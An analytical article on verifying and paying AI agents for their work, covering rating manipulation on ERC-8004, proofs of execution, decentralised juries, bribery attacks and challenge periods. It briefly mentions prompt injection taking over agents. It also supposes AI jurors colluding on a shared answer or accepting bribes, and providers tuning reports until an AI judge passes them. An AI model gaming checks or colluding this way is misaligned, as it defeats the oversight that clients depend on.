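The reputation registry's only rule against cheating is that an agent's owner and authorised operators can't rate it. They can get around this by opening a new wallet. A reviewer doesn't need to have hired the agent or dealt with it in any other way. Xiong and colleagues measured the results on three blockchains as of mid-May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
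|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Some reviewers may have paid for real work without attaching the evidence. To test this, Xiong and colleagues checked how many reviewers on Base had sent any payment of the type used by x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for web requests in digital dollars, during the study. Only 6.2 percent had.

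Of the 219 evidence files from Ethereum ratings that Sun and colleagues could parse, none had a task or job number in the fields they searched. Two pointed to real payments, but neither identified the work being paid for, and one named the wrong blockchain.

The scores are also easy to move. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and a rating can be almost any number. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single new rating of

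(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

moves the average to any target *t*. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero. Limiting ratings to a maximum of 100 prevents this trick, but then an attacker can just submit several perfect ratings. Getting from *m* up to *t* takes

*n* × (*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*)

of them, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 would need four perfect ratings to reach 90. Most agents have so few ratings that, on every chain, the typical agent needed only one. On Base that costs about a quarter of a cent, while the typical agent there had received 70 cents in payments.

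The standard's specification warns against averaging everyone's ratings and expects clients to choose reviewers they trust or use an outside scoring service. This advice relies on a system for rating reviewers, which Xiong and colleagues found doesn't exist yet. The ratings also often measure different things. Some are scores out of 100, some are yes-or-no answers, and more than 700 on Base are an agent's revenue in dollars.

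The figures on coordination need more caution than the others. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the account that first funded it, and flagged reviewers with a common source. But a platform that sets up wallets for unrelated users would produce the same pattern. BNB Smart Chain had only 76 reviewers, so the 59.2 percent flagged there comes to 45 wallets. The behaviour of the largest groups is harder to explain innocently, since they gave long lists of agents the same scores and labels. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

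An honest track record shows how often earlier clients were satisfied. That helps a client choose a provider, but it doesn't establish whether a particular report is good. The agent's owner may have replaced the model behind it since those jobs. And a long record of jobs worth 2.50 dollars is weak evidence of what an agent will do when 1,000 dollars is at stake.

A good record can still give the provider a reason to be honest. If an evaluator would approve anything, cheating on the example job earns the provider 600 dollars more than honest work. But if the provider then loses two later jobs with a profit of 400 dollars each, cheating leaves it 200 dollars worse off. This works only if the client notices that the report is bad, other clients believe the complaint, and the provider can't start again under a new name. On ERC-8004 today, the provider can create another identity and buy it a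 good rating for less than a cent.

### How to prove that a program ran

A proof of execution concerns what a computer did, so it doesn't rely on anyone's opinion. The three main ways to produce one require trust in quite different things.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a computation was done correctly without seeing the private data it used. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system of this general kind for language models, although its proofs don't yet hide anything.

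The provider first publishes a commitment to the model, a short code computed from all of the model's parameters, so that the provider can't swap in a cheaper model later. It then runs the model on the client's prompt and commits to every intermediate value. Each step of the calculation becomes an equation that these values must satisfy. A long text involves hundreds of billions of values, too many for the client to check, so the proof system combines the equations into a few claims about polynomials (expressions such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1) and tests those claims at random points.

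Random testing works because two different polynomials with no power of *x* higher than *d* are equal for at most *d* values of *x*. A provider that has altered any step is claiming that two different polynomials are the same, and they will almost certainly differ at a point chosen at random from a huge set. Sable draws most of its points from a set of about 2¹²⁴ values. The points come from a hash of the proof so far, so the provider can't choose them and anyone can repeat the check later.

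Ordinary language models use rounded decimal arithmetic, and the results can change slightly with the hardware. Sable therefore proves the execution of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and the provider has to serve that version. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same first choice of next token (a word or word fragment) as the original 86.3 percent of the time on a standard text. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

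Proving a model's execution used to be impractically slow for models of a useful size, and it still is on ordinary processors. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports about 104 seconds of proving for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model with the older system zkLLM. The paper's own method takes milliseconds because it checks values along selected paths through the network instead of proving the whole calculation.

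Solberg needed 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. That is 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but the proof costs 6.4 cents. If the provider in the example job called the model 200 times at that length, proving every call would cost 12.80 dollars and take a little over five hours on one processor. With 16,384 tokens per call, it would take 22 hours and cost about 55 dollars at the same hourly rate. Several processors could share the work to finish sooner, and for a 1,000-dollar job the price is no longer a serious objection.

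Each of Sable's 4,096-token proofs is about 135 megabytes, which is too large for a blockchain contract, so somebody has to check it elsewhere and report the result. This again relies on an evaluator, though one whose lies are much easier to catch. Each proof also leaks a little information about the model, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal its parameters, so Sable suits only models that are already public. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve hides the parameters and handles a 400-billion-parameter model, with proofs of about 19 megabytes. But by default each proof covers a single token, and the number of proofs for one commitment is limited. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial model services, removes that limit by using fresh random masking in every proof. It needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or roughly a terabyte for a model the size of Qwen2.5-32B.

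#### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. When the program starts, the hardware computes a hash of the code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The client compares the hash with the one it expects. If they match, and the signature also covers the output, the client has evidence that this exact program produced that output.

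This is much less work than a zero-knowledge proof, but the client has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that NVIDIA's description of the protected mode on its H100 processor excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". This matters here because the provider may own the machine and has 1,000 dollars to gain from tampering with it. Renting the hardware from a cloud company that has no stake in the job is safer.

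#### Signed records of web sessions

Agents do much of their work through websites and online services, which the provider doesn't control and can't run in a sealed processor. When a browser connects to a secure site, it can verify that it has reached the right server, but it can't prove to anyone else what the server sent. Both ends hold the same secret keys, so the browser could have forged the reply.

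TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, solves this by adding a witness called a notary. The agent and the notary each hold part of the key on the agent's side, so neither can forge a message alone. The notary doesn't see the contents. After the session, the notary signs a commitment to the encrypted conversation. The agent can then reveal some parts of the conversation, such as an order number, and hide others, such as a password.

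The provider in the example job could use this to prove that it downloaded the sales records from the client's server on a certain day. The proof would show what the server sent, but not whether the data was true. An agent can also leave out sessions that make it look bad, and a notary can conspire with the provider to forge a proof.

### A design that pays on proof

Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessPay*, combine these tools into a complete payment system, which they call "verify-then-pay". In the example job it would work like this:

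1. The client's agent records what the client wants, what the provider has offered and how much it may spend. The client approves these terms, and the 1,000 dollars goes into escrow.
2. The provider's agent does the work. TLSNotary records the instruction that assigned the job, the calls to the AI model and the calls to outside tools.
3. A group of validators checks these records. They go into a bundle called a Proof of Task Execution, along with a signed token that identifies the agent's code and a statement from trusted hardware.
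4. A hash of the bundle goes on the blockchain. If it meets the requirements set for this type of agent, the escrow contract pays the provider, and if verification fails or time runs out, the client gets a refund.

The amount of checking depends on the price. Payments under 10 dollars mostly don't use the session records, and those over 1,000 dollars need several notaries or additional hardware evidence. The example job is at the top of the middle tier, which gets the standard process.

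TessPay should work well for shopping, one of the two uses Goenka and colleagues describe. If the client wants a certain pair of headphones for under $200, a signed record of the shop's order confirmation is very close to the acceptance condition. But for the sales report, the provider can complete every step and still deliver nonsense. The bundle would prove that a particular agent read the sales records, called a particular model and returned the model's text.

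Goenka and colleagues defend the design with four attack scenarios, such as a fake deposit and a payout without proof, and none involves a provider that follows the procedure but does the job badly. They acknowledge in their plans for future work that yes-or-no proofs can miss partial failures. They propose adding AI models to assess output quality, which would bring back the AI judge and its error rates.

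They also count trusted hardware as a defence against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or message take over an agent. This seems doubtful. The hardware can show that nobody changed the agent's code, but an injected instruction arrives as ordinary input, which the unchanged code may well act on.

Stone (2026) starts from the same gap in *ADRP*, a draft protocol for disputes between agents, and rejects the idea that "a valid cryptographic proof bundle equals contractual satisfaction". Stone, who works for a company in this market, adds that every earlier design had assumed this. That is overstated, since ERC-8183 lets the evaluator decide whether a proof is enough, but it is a fair criticism of any system that pays automatically on proof of execution.

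### When a proof does settle it

A proof can settle whether the provider has earned its money when the proved statement is the acceptance condition itself. This is sometimes the case when the client is buying only a computation. A client who pays for one answer from a specified model wants to know that this model, and not a cheaper one, produced it, and a system like Sable proves this. *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes a working contract on a test network that checks a proof that an agreed program handled the request and pays the provider in the same transaction.

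The database half of the example job can also work this way, provided the proof is about the result and not the procedure. If the provider proves only that it ran the agreed cleaning program, the program could still have merged the married couple who share an email address. The provider should instead prove that the delivered file passes the agreed tests when compared with the client's original, with both files identified by their hashes. This proof would not rule out errors that the tests miss. The client could run the tests itself, but the escrow contract can't access the files, and either side could misreport the results. The proof lets the contract confirm that the tests passed without putting the customer data on a public blockchain.

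Nobody knows how to write the statement that a proof would have to establish for the report. A proof can show that a particular model wrote the report from a particular database, but the client ordered sound conclusions, and a program can't check whether conclusions are sound.

Even a perfect proof about the database shows only that a clean file with a certain hash exists, so the provider could collect the money without handing the file over. Sun and colleagues describe a research prototype called A402 that uses trusted hardware to tie payment to delivery of the result. Without such a system, the contract needs another way to ensure that the client receives the file.

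## Why would a jury paid to agree tell the truth?

No program can decide whether the sales report's conclusions are sound, and either side can bribe a single evaluator. The escrow contract could put the question to several strangers, let the majority decide, and pay the jurors who voted with it. Nobody checks the votes against the truth, but the designers of such juries still expect honest answers because each juror has to guess how the others will vote, and the truth is usually the easiest guess.

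### Guessing what the others will say

The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate when they can't communicate. *SchellingCoin* (Buterin, 2014) gives the example of two prisoners who go free only if they pick the same number from a list of eight. Random picks would match one time in eight. But one of the numbers is 100000 and the rest look arbitrary, so most people choose 100000 and expect the other prisoner to do the same. An answer that people converge on in this way is called a Schelling point.

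Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, proposed using this idea to build an oracle, a mechanism that supplies a blockchain program with a fact about the outside world. To report the price of ether in dollars, for example, each participant first submits a hash of the price and then reveals the price. The program sorts the answers and rewards everyone between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Buterin compares this to police questioning suspects separately, because the suspects can match their stories more easily by telling the truth than by inventing the same lie.

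A yes-or-no vote is enough to settle a dispute over an agent's work. Each juror votes to accept or reject the work, and earns a reward *P* for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise.

| | Most others vote to accept | Most others vote to reject |
|---|---|---|
| You vote to accept | *P* | 0 |
| You vote to reject | 0 | *P* |

Many later versions also take money from the minority. In either case, the payment doesn't depend on whether the work was any good. When all jurors vote the same way, none gains by switching, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to vote truthfully and also for everyone to vote falsely. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (Caragiannis and Schwartzbach, 2022) proves this for every rule that pays jurors according to how many others voted the same way. Each equilibrium in which the jury is probably right has a mirror image in which it is wrong with the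 same probability.

The case for these juries therefore depends on the truth standing out more than the alternatives. Buterin's police analogy is weaker here than it is for prices. Liars who can't communicate will name different false prices, but a vote on the sales report has only one false answer, so they would all give the same one. Jurors could also converge on a simple habit, such as always siding with the client.

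### How Kleros pays its jurors

Kleros, the best-known court of this kind, has run on Ethereum since 2019. Lesaege, George and Ast (2021), in *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2*, describe how it handles a case:

1. People who want to be jurors buy the court's token, PNK, and stake it in a specialised court, such as one for website quality. They can lose part of this stake.
2. When a dispute arrives, the program draws jurors at random, often three. The more tokens someone stakes, the more likely the program is to pick them, and it can pick the same person more than once and give them several votes.
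3. The jurors read the evidence. Each submits a hash of their vote, their address and a random number, so that nobody can see the vote or copy it.
4. The jurors then reveal their votes, and the program checks them against the hashes. The option with the most votes wins the round.
5. A party that disagrees can pay for an appeal. If the last panel had *N* jurors, the next has 2*N* + 1, so three jurors become 7, then 15, then 31.
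6. When the appeals end, the program settles every round according to the final ruling.

A juror who voted against the final ruling loses a deposit *D* for each vote. In each round, the jurors who voted for it get their deposits back and share that round's fees and lost deposits equally.

Because payment depends on the final ruling, a juror can profit from being outvoted. Suppose two of the three jurors accept a worthless report, the third rejects it, and a larger panel later rejects it too. The third juror collects all the first-round fees and the other two jurors' deposits. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect. Jurors should therefore try to predict what the last panel will decide, rather than how their fellow jurors will vote. The later panels haven't been drawn at the time of the first vote, which makes it harder to agree on a lie with them.

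A juror can get around the secrecy in step 3 by sharing the random number, which proves how they voted. In *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros*, a thread on an Ethereum research forum, one of the court's developers described another way. A juror can write a smart contract that burns a deposit unless they vote a certain way, then show the contract to the other jurors.

### The price of a verdict

*Accord* (Schuh, 2026) proposes a similar court for the Solana blockchain and gives a numerical example of a dispute. Accord is a design that Schuh checked with formulas and a simulation, so the numbers are not usage data.

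A client has put 2,000 dollars in escrow for web development and says the developer didn't deliver. The escrow program files the dispute for 20 dollars, which covers 5 dollars per juror for three jurors and a 5-dollar deposit that is returned if nobody appeals. Each juror has staked at least 1,000 units of some token. The jurors receive the evidence, vote in secret and then reveal their votes. Two side with the client, and each earns 7 dollars plus half of the 200 units that the third juror loses. Neither party appeals within the 72 hours allowed, so the client gets the 2,000 dollars back. The case takes about four days and costs 15 dollars plus transaction fees.

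This is cheap for the example job, at 1.5 percent of the price, and only disputed jobs would incur it. It is far too expensive for the average agent job on Base, which seems to be worth about 2.50 dollars.

Appeals cost more. The appellant pays the new jurors, puts up an equal amount as a refundable bond, and adds 5 dollars to a pool for successful appellants. At 5 dollars per juror, the total is 75 dollars for a panel of 7, 155 for a panel of 15, and 315 for a panel of 31, the largest panel Accord uses.

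Appeals exist largely to make bribery expensive. Assume the staked units are dollars. A juror who takes a bribe gives up at least the 5-dollar fee and risks the 200-dollar deposit, so a briber must pay each one about 205 dollars. Buying two of the first three jurors costs 410 dollars, which is less than the 1,000 dollars a dishonest client would get back while keeping the report. But if the provider appeals every time, the client must also buy 4 of 7 jurors, then 8 of 15, then 16 of 31. All 30 votes together cost at least 6,150 dollars, far more than the job is worth.

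The protection works only if the provider would actually appeal. The provider might need 545 dollars to defend a 1,000-dollar payment, although 265 dollars of that is bonds it would get back. Schuh also notes that an attacker can pay the losing side to let the deadline pass. Our client could spend 410 dollars on the first panel, offer the provider another 300 not to appeal, and still come out ahead.

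### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe, devised by Andrew Miller, that may cost the attacker nothing, whereas an ordinary briber has to pay for every vote.

In the simplest version of the game, the reward is 5 dollars and there are no deposits. Suppose the report is worthless, so honest jurors would reject it. The provider sets up a smart contract that pays 5.01 dollars to every juror who votes to accept, but only if the jury rejects the report. The extra cent is the "epsilon", a small amount on top of the normal reward *P*.

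| | Most others vote to reject | Most others vote to accept |
|---|---|---|
| You vote to reject (true) | 5 | 0 |
| You vote to accept (false) | 5.01 | 5 |

Voting to accept the report now pays more whatever the other jurors do, so jurors who care only about money will all accept it, even if each expects the attack to fail. The condition for the bribe then isn't met, and the provider collects 1,000 dollars without paying anyone.

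This result depends on several assumptions. The jurors must have no scruples and must trust the promise. The smart contract makes the promise easier to trust, because votes become public when jurors reveal them and the contract can pay automatically. The provider must be able to lock up enough money to cover every bribe. Each juror must also assume that their own vote won't decide the outcome and that no later panel will overrule this one.

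Deposits raise the bribe an attacker must promise. If a juror who votes against the ruling loses 200 dollars, the bribe has to exceed 205 dollars instead of 5. The attacker still pays nothing if the attack works, but only attackers with plenty of capital can make a believable offer.

Jurors could also respond by exploiting the briber together. If 51 percent reject the report and 49 percent accept it, the true answer wins, the first group earns the normal reward, and the second collects the bribe. But anyone in the first group can earn a cent more by switching to the second, and if enough jurors switch, the false answer wins and nobody gets a bribe. Buterin thought that someone might find a cleverer scheme of this type but that designers shouldn't count on it.

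Appeals do more, at least under Kleros's rules. Suppose a panel of *M* jurors all take the bribe except one, and a later panel overrules them. With a fee of *f* per juror, the lone honest juror earns *M* × *f* + (*M* − 1) × *D*. To make lying the better choice even then, the bribe has to beat this sum and also cover the liar's own deposit, which comes to *M* × (*f* + *D*). The attacker must offer that to all *M* jurors, so it has to lock up

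*M*² × (*f* + *D*).

With Accord's figures, that is $1,845 for a panel of 3 and $46,125 for a panel of 15. An attacker can avoid this by offering the bribe only in whichever round turns out to be last, but then jurors who expect an appeal have no reason to accept.

If an attacker wins the final appeal, the last defence is a fork. Token holders who reject the ruling move to a new copy of the court, leaving the attacker with tokens that few people want. Lesaege and colleagues proposed a formal procedure for this in 2021 but hadn't built it. A fork wouldn't return the 1,000 dollars, and no community would split over a sum that small.

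Buterin pointed out that Bitcoin has the same weakness in theory. An attacker could promise miners slightly more than their normal reward for working on a false version of the ledger, payable only if that version loses. Bitcoin had survived regardless, perhaps because enough people behave honestly or doubt that such attacks will succeed.

### Cats on a list of dogs

Kleros tested the bribe with real money in its 2018 pilot, Doges on Trial. People submitted pictures for a list of "doges" (Shiba Inu dogs from an internet joke), and jurors ruled on disputed entries. Kleros offered a prize to anyone who got a picture of a cat onto the list, and raised it from 2 to 50 ether, according to LexDAO's *The Case of the 50 ETH Doge*.

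Kleros' *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2* covers seven disputes in which attackers used smart contracts to offer this kind of bribe. In six of them, the bribe applied to the first two rounds. One cat won its second round by two votes to one, but a community member appealed, and a third panel, which was offered no bribe, rejected the cat by 14 votes to none. In the seventh dispute, the attacker promised to pay only in the last round, and the case went through all six rounds the pilot allowed. Jurors in the sixth round knew that nobody could appeal further, so the bribe was guaranteed, but they still rejected the cat by 98 votes to 24.

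Across all the rounds with a guaranteed bribe, about a fifth of the 163 votes went to the attacker. On the theory, nearly all of them should have. Kleros suggests several reasons:

- The early jurors liked the project and wanted it to succeed.
- Understanding why the bribe was worth taking meant reading a technical blog post.
- Jurors couldn't be sure that an attacker's contract had no trapdoor.
- Some jurors said that the bribes were too small.

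This is good evidence that the simple theory doesn't describe how people behave, but weaker evidence of how safe a court would be for paid work. The 163 votes came from a pool of only 49 addresses, and jurors who voted more than once mostly did the same thing each time, so a few principled people could account for much of the result. The question was also easy, since anyone can tell a cat from a dog. A juror who is unsure whether a report is sound can more easily persuade themselves that the bribed answer is right.

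### Is it worth reading the evidence?

A juror can do damage without taking a bribe, by not reading the evidence. A flat fee gives jurors no reason to read it, since they would earn the same by tossing a coin. Paying jurors to agree with each other is meant to give them a reason, but Caragiannis and Schwartzbach proved that under every such payment rule, it is an equilibrium for nobody to make any effort. If the other jurors are all tossing coins, reading the evidence won't help you match them.

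The model also has better equilibria, and simulations with juries of 100 tested which equilibria jurors would reach. Each juror chooses how much effort to make. With no effort, a juror's opinion is right half the time. One unit of effort raises that to about 82 percent for a well-informed juror but lowers it to about 18 percent for a misinformed one, who gets further from the truth by studying the case. Jurors don't know which type they are. After each round, they see how the others voted and adjust.

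When the reward was below about 2.5 units of effort, the verdicts were mostly random. Above that level, the jury became very reliable if enough of its members were well informed, and consistently wrong if too few were. Higher pay therefore strengthens whatever tendency the jurors already have. The jurors also had to make a real effort from the start, or their verdicts stayed close to random.

Lesaege and colleagues give a formula for setting the fee. There are *M* jurors, and one who does the work backs the winning answer with probability *p* and spends effort worth *e*. A lazy juror spends nothing and guesses the winner with probability *t*. If the other jurors all do the work, the average earnings are

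honest juror: (*f* + *D*) × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*) − *D* − *e*

lazy juror: (*t* / *p*) × (*f* + *D*) × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*) − *D*

In the example job, a competent check costs 50 dollars. Suppose there are three jurors, the deposit is 200 dollars, and a careful juror picks the winner 80 percent of the time. With Accord's 5-dollar fee, a careful juror loses about 47 dollars per case. The fee covers only about 3.36 dollars' worth of work, which may be enough to check whether a website exists but not whether a sales report follows from a database.

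Careful work pays only if the fee exceeds 52 dollars per juror, or 156 dollars for the panel. The table shows what happens with slightly higher fees and two deposit sizes.

| | Fee 55, deposit 200 | Fee 60, deposit 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful juror, right 80% of the time | 3 | 2 |
| Coin toss, right 50% | −42 | −343 |
| Always votes for the usual winner, right 70% | 21 | −80 |

With the smaller deposit, a juror who can guess the winner 70 percent of the time without looking at the evidence earns more than one who reads all of it. That rate is plausible. Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* reports that roughly 70 percent of all votes in the pilot were for "not doge", and asks whether a program that always voted that way would have made money. Disputes over agents' work could be as lopsided if most complaints are justified, or if most are not.

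The larger deposit solves this, but the careful juror now makes 2 dollars on average and loses 1,000 dollars in one case out of five. Few people would take that job, and those who did might be the ones who overestimate their own judgment. The deposit is also nearly 17 times the fee, while Schuh gives 2 to 10 times as a common range.

### When the truth doesn't stand out

Lesaege and colleagues accept that many disputes have no obvious right answer. They rely on Schelling's finding that some answers are still more likely than others to occur to people, and argue that an honest juror can tolerate losing some cases as long as they come out ahead overall. A critical essay titled *Kleros* replies that how much an answer stands out depends on the time, place and people involved.

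The sales report is a harder case because it may have a right answer that is easy to miss. Suppose the report attributes a fall in sales to a price rise, and one juror rebuilds the figures and finds that the fall began a month before the price rise. The other two jurors will probably skim the report and accept it. Early critics of Kleros objected that the court pays such a juror to vote with the expected majority instead of reporting the better answer.

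The "lone voice" payment partly answers this. Let *q* be the probability that the final ruling will go the juror's way, and suppose that the juror expects to be the only one on the panel who votes to reject. Under Kleros's rules, rejecting earns *q* × *M* × (*f* + *D*) − *D* on average, while joining the others earns (1 − *q*) × (*f* + *D*) − *D*. Rejecting is therefore better when

*q* > 1 / (*M* + 1).

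On a panel of three, the juror should vote honestly if the chance of being vindicated on appeal is more than one in four. That threshold is fairly low, but somebody has to pay for an appeal, and the next panel has to notice the mistake. The juror can make the mistake easier to notice by publishing the calculation along with the vote. If the client is unlikely to appeal over 1,000 dollars, accepting the bad report is safer.

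Appeals also may not bring in more expertise. In Kleros, a case can move up from a specialised court to a more general one, where more people have staked tokens and bribery is harder, but the jurors may know less about the subject. Under the top court's policy, jurors should uphold the earlier ruling if they lack the skills to judge the case and see no sign of an attack. This is sensible, but a higher court may then only check for corruption, and an honest mistake by three specialists can survive every appeal. A larger panel only partly makes up for weak jurors. By Schuh's calculation, a panel of 31 independent jurors who are each right 55 percent of the time reaches the right verdict only 71 percent of the time.

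Accord lets a court admit only jurors with a credential, such as membership of a professional society. That should improve their judgment, but it shrinks the pool, which makes it easier to find and bribe the people in it. Members of one profession may also make the same mistakes.

Another difficulty is that jurors can't judge the report properly without the sales database, which contains customers' details. Accord puts only a hash of the evidence on the blockchain and lets an operator send an encrypted copy to each juror. The operator and all the jurors can read everything, and there could be 56 jurors after three appeals. A client who can't share the data could provide a summary instead, but then the jury would be judging the report against whatever the client chose to include.

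Jurors paid to agree may not settle on the right partial payment for work of middling quality. Kleros jurors choose from a fixed list, and similar options can split the honest vote. If the list offers a refund, a week's extension and an eight-day extension, the refund can win even though most jurors wanted to give the provider more time. Accord can ask each juror for a number, such as the share of the price that the provider deserves. It takes the median and pays the jurors who came within 1 percent of it. But a juror who thinks the report is worth 62 percent of the price has little reason to say so, because half is a much more obvious number to agree on, as 100000 was for the prisoners.

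### How often does the jury get it right?

*Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) reports that Kleros had settled more than 1,500 disputes by March 2023, or about one a day since it opened. They included disputes over curated lists, escrow, insurance and token listings. Aragon Court, which worked similarly, had settled fewer than 50. Kleros is still running, and said in its May update that it was developing contracts for a second version of the court (Kleros, 2026).

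This record shows that strangers will stake money and turn up to vote, but it is small compared with the market for agents' work. If 1 percent of the 412,000 agent jobs that ASPERN counted on Base had ended in a dispute, there would have been more than 4,000 cases.

Much less is known about accuracy. Schwartzbach (2020), in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, found no empirical study of how often Kleros rules wrongly, and treated the claim that its jurors converge on the truth as a conjecture. The error rate matters for escrow. In Schwartzbach's own design, each side of a dispute stakes money on winning, and honesty is reliably the best strategy only if the arbiter is wrong less than half the time.

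The court's own records can't show whether jurors are right, because the court pays jurors to agree and you'd expect a high rate of agreement either way. A proper test would send jurors cases whose correct answers are known from another source. In the early forum thread, Kleros's developers mentioned having data on real marketplace disputes and how customer service had resolved them. Those disputes would be a start, although customer service also makes mistakes.

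### Jurors that are AI models

A panel of AI models could read the report and the database in minutes, for far less than 50 dollars each. This would mostly solve the problem of lazy jurors and make juries affordable for smaller jobs, and an appeal wouldn't have to take days.

But AI jurors have an easier way to agree than finding the truth. If most of them run the same popular model with similar instructions, each can predict the others' votes from its own answer. That answer becomes the Schelling point, even when it is wrong. With randomness switched off, three copies of a local model like those Sun and colleagues tested would always vote the same way, collect their fees and never lose a deposit. An appeal to 31 copies would return the same verdict.

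The payment rule would also discourage jurors from using a better model. A juror with a stronger model might find the flaw in the sales report, but no other juror would vote with it, and there would be almost no chance of a later panel agreeing with it, since every panel would use the same popular model. The juror would earn more by switching to that model. The provider could also check the report with the popular model and rewrite it until it passed.

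Bribery might also become easier. Kleros thought that some human jurors turned down the bribe because understanding it was too much trouble. An AI juror can read a smart contract in seconds and work out what each vote pays. Whether it takes the bribe would then depend on its training and its operator's instructions, and one operator may run many jurors.

A court could require several different models on each panel and use trusted hardware to confirm which ones the jurors ran. This would make shared mistakes less likely, but each juror would still earn the most by predicting the others' answers. A stronger remedy is to mix in test cases whose answers the court already knows and base much of the pay on those. Jurors would then have a reason to answer correctly even when they expected the others to disagree, as long as they couldn't tell which cases were tests. Somebody would have to write the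 test cases and keep the answers secret, and the jurors would have to trust that person.

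## How does a challenge period work, and who bothers to check?

Paying a jury, even a cheap one, is wasteful when nobody objects to the work. An optimistic mechanism treats a claim as true unless somebody disputes it within a fixed time, called the challenge period, so honestly done jobs can settle without a vote. This works only if bad work is disputed, so someone needs a reason to check the agent's report before the period ends.

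### A claim, a bond and two hours

UMA runs a widely used oracle of this kind, for questions such as who won an election. It could settle the example job as follows:

1. The escrow contract asks whether the database and the report meet the order. The request includes instructions for answering, the size of the bond and the length of the challenge period.
2. The provider answers yes and posts the bond, say 500 dollars. Anyone else could have answered too, but UMA takes only one answer per request.
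3. Until the period ends, anyone can dispute the answer by posting a bond of the same size.
4. If nobody does, the answer stands. The provider gets its bond back and the escrow contract pays it 1,000 dollars.
5. If somebody does, people who have staked UMA's token vote on the question. They have 24 hours to submit secret votes and another 24 to reveal them. Each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake, and an answer needs 65 percent of all staked tokens to win. The losing side forfeits its bond, half of it to the winner and half to UMA.

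UMA's *FAQs* say a disputed case takes two to four days, and a vote without a clear enough result moves to the next round. A voter who votes against the majority or misses the vote loses about 0.1 percent of their stake. That's $10 for someone with $10,000 staked, far less than the $200 deposit in Accord's example. As in Kleros, the voters earn money by agreeing with each other.

The default challenge period is two hours, but applications use anything from 15 minutes to two days. Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events, typically requires a $750 bond and allows two hours for challenges. The first dispute on Polymarket only starts a new round with a new answer, and a second dispute triggers the vote. In a newer version of UMA's oracle, designated managers can set the bond and the challenge period for individual requests (OpenZeppelin, 2025).

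### When nobody answers

Under ERC-8183, the client gets a refund if the evaluator never responds, so an agent can go unpaid for good work. With a challenge period, the work is accepted unless someone objects, so a client that doesn't check can lose 1,000 dollars on a worthless report.

Work is accepted automatically if nobody disputes it during the challenge period, so an evaluator can't extort a share of the provider's payment by withholding approval. A stranger could still threaten to dispute good work, but would have to risk a 500-dollar bond to dispute it. The worst likely outcome for the provider is being paid a few days late.

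The two systems can work together, because ERC-8183 lets a smart contract act as the evaluator. The client and provider could name a contract that approves the work when the challenge period ends without a dispute. They would have to set the job to expire late enough to leave time for a vote. Otherwise the client could dispute good work just before the job expired and get an automatic refund.

Sharma (2026) is more cautious about treating silence as approval in *PACT*, a draft internet standard for contracts between agents. By default, the provider gets paid only after a verifier approves the work. The parties can instead choose payment after a challenge period in which nobody objects, but the draft forbids them to rely on outside challengers alone, since no outsider is obliged to check the work.

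### The verifier's dilemma

Suppose the only potential checker is a stranger with no stake in the job beyond the reward for catching a cheat. With a 500-dollar bond and UMA's half share, that reward is 250 dollars, and a competent check costs 50 dollars. Honest work still costs the provider 600 dollars, and worthless work costs nothing. For simplicity, assume that a check always reveals bad work and disputes always end correctly.

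| | The stranger checks | The stranger doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| The provider works honestly | Provider 400, stranger −50 | Provider 400, stranger 0 |
| The provider cheats | Provider −500, stranger 200 | Provider 1,000, stranger 0 |

If the provider is always honest, the stranger saves money by not checking. But if the stranger never checks, the provider earns more by cheating, which makes checking worthwhile again. This is called the verifier's dilemma. In the only equilibrium, the provider randomly chooses whether to cheat and the stranger randomly chooses whether to check.

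Let *P* be the price, *e* the effort that cheating saves, *S* the provider's bond, *c* the cost of a check and *r* the reward for catching a cheat. If the provider cheats with probability *x*, checking earns the stranger *x* × *r* − *c* on average, so the stranger breaks even when

*x* = *c* / *r*.

If the stranger checks with probability *y*, the provider earns the same from honest work as from cheating when *P* − *e* = (1 − *y*) × *P* − *y* × *S*, which gives

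*y* = *e* / (*P* + *S*).

The client pays for bad work when the provider cheats and the stranger doesn't check.

| Bond | Reward | Provider cheats | Stranger checks | Jobs that are bad and paid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 20% | 40% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 4% |

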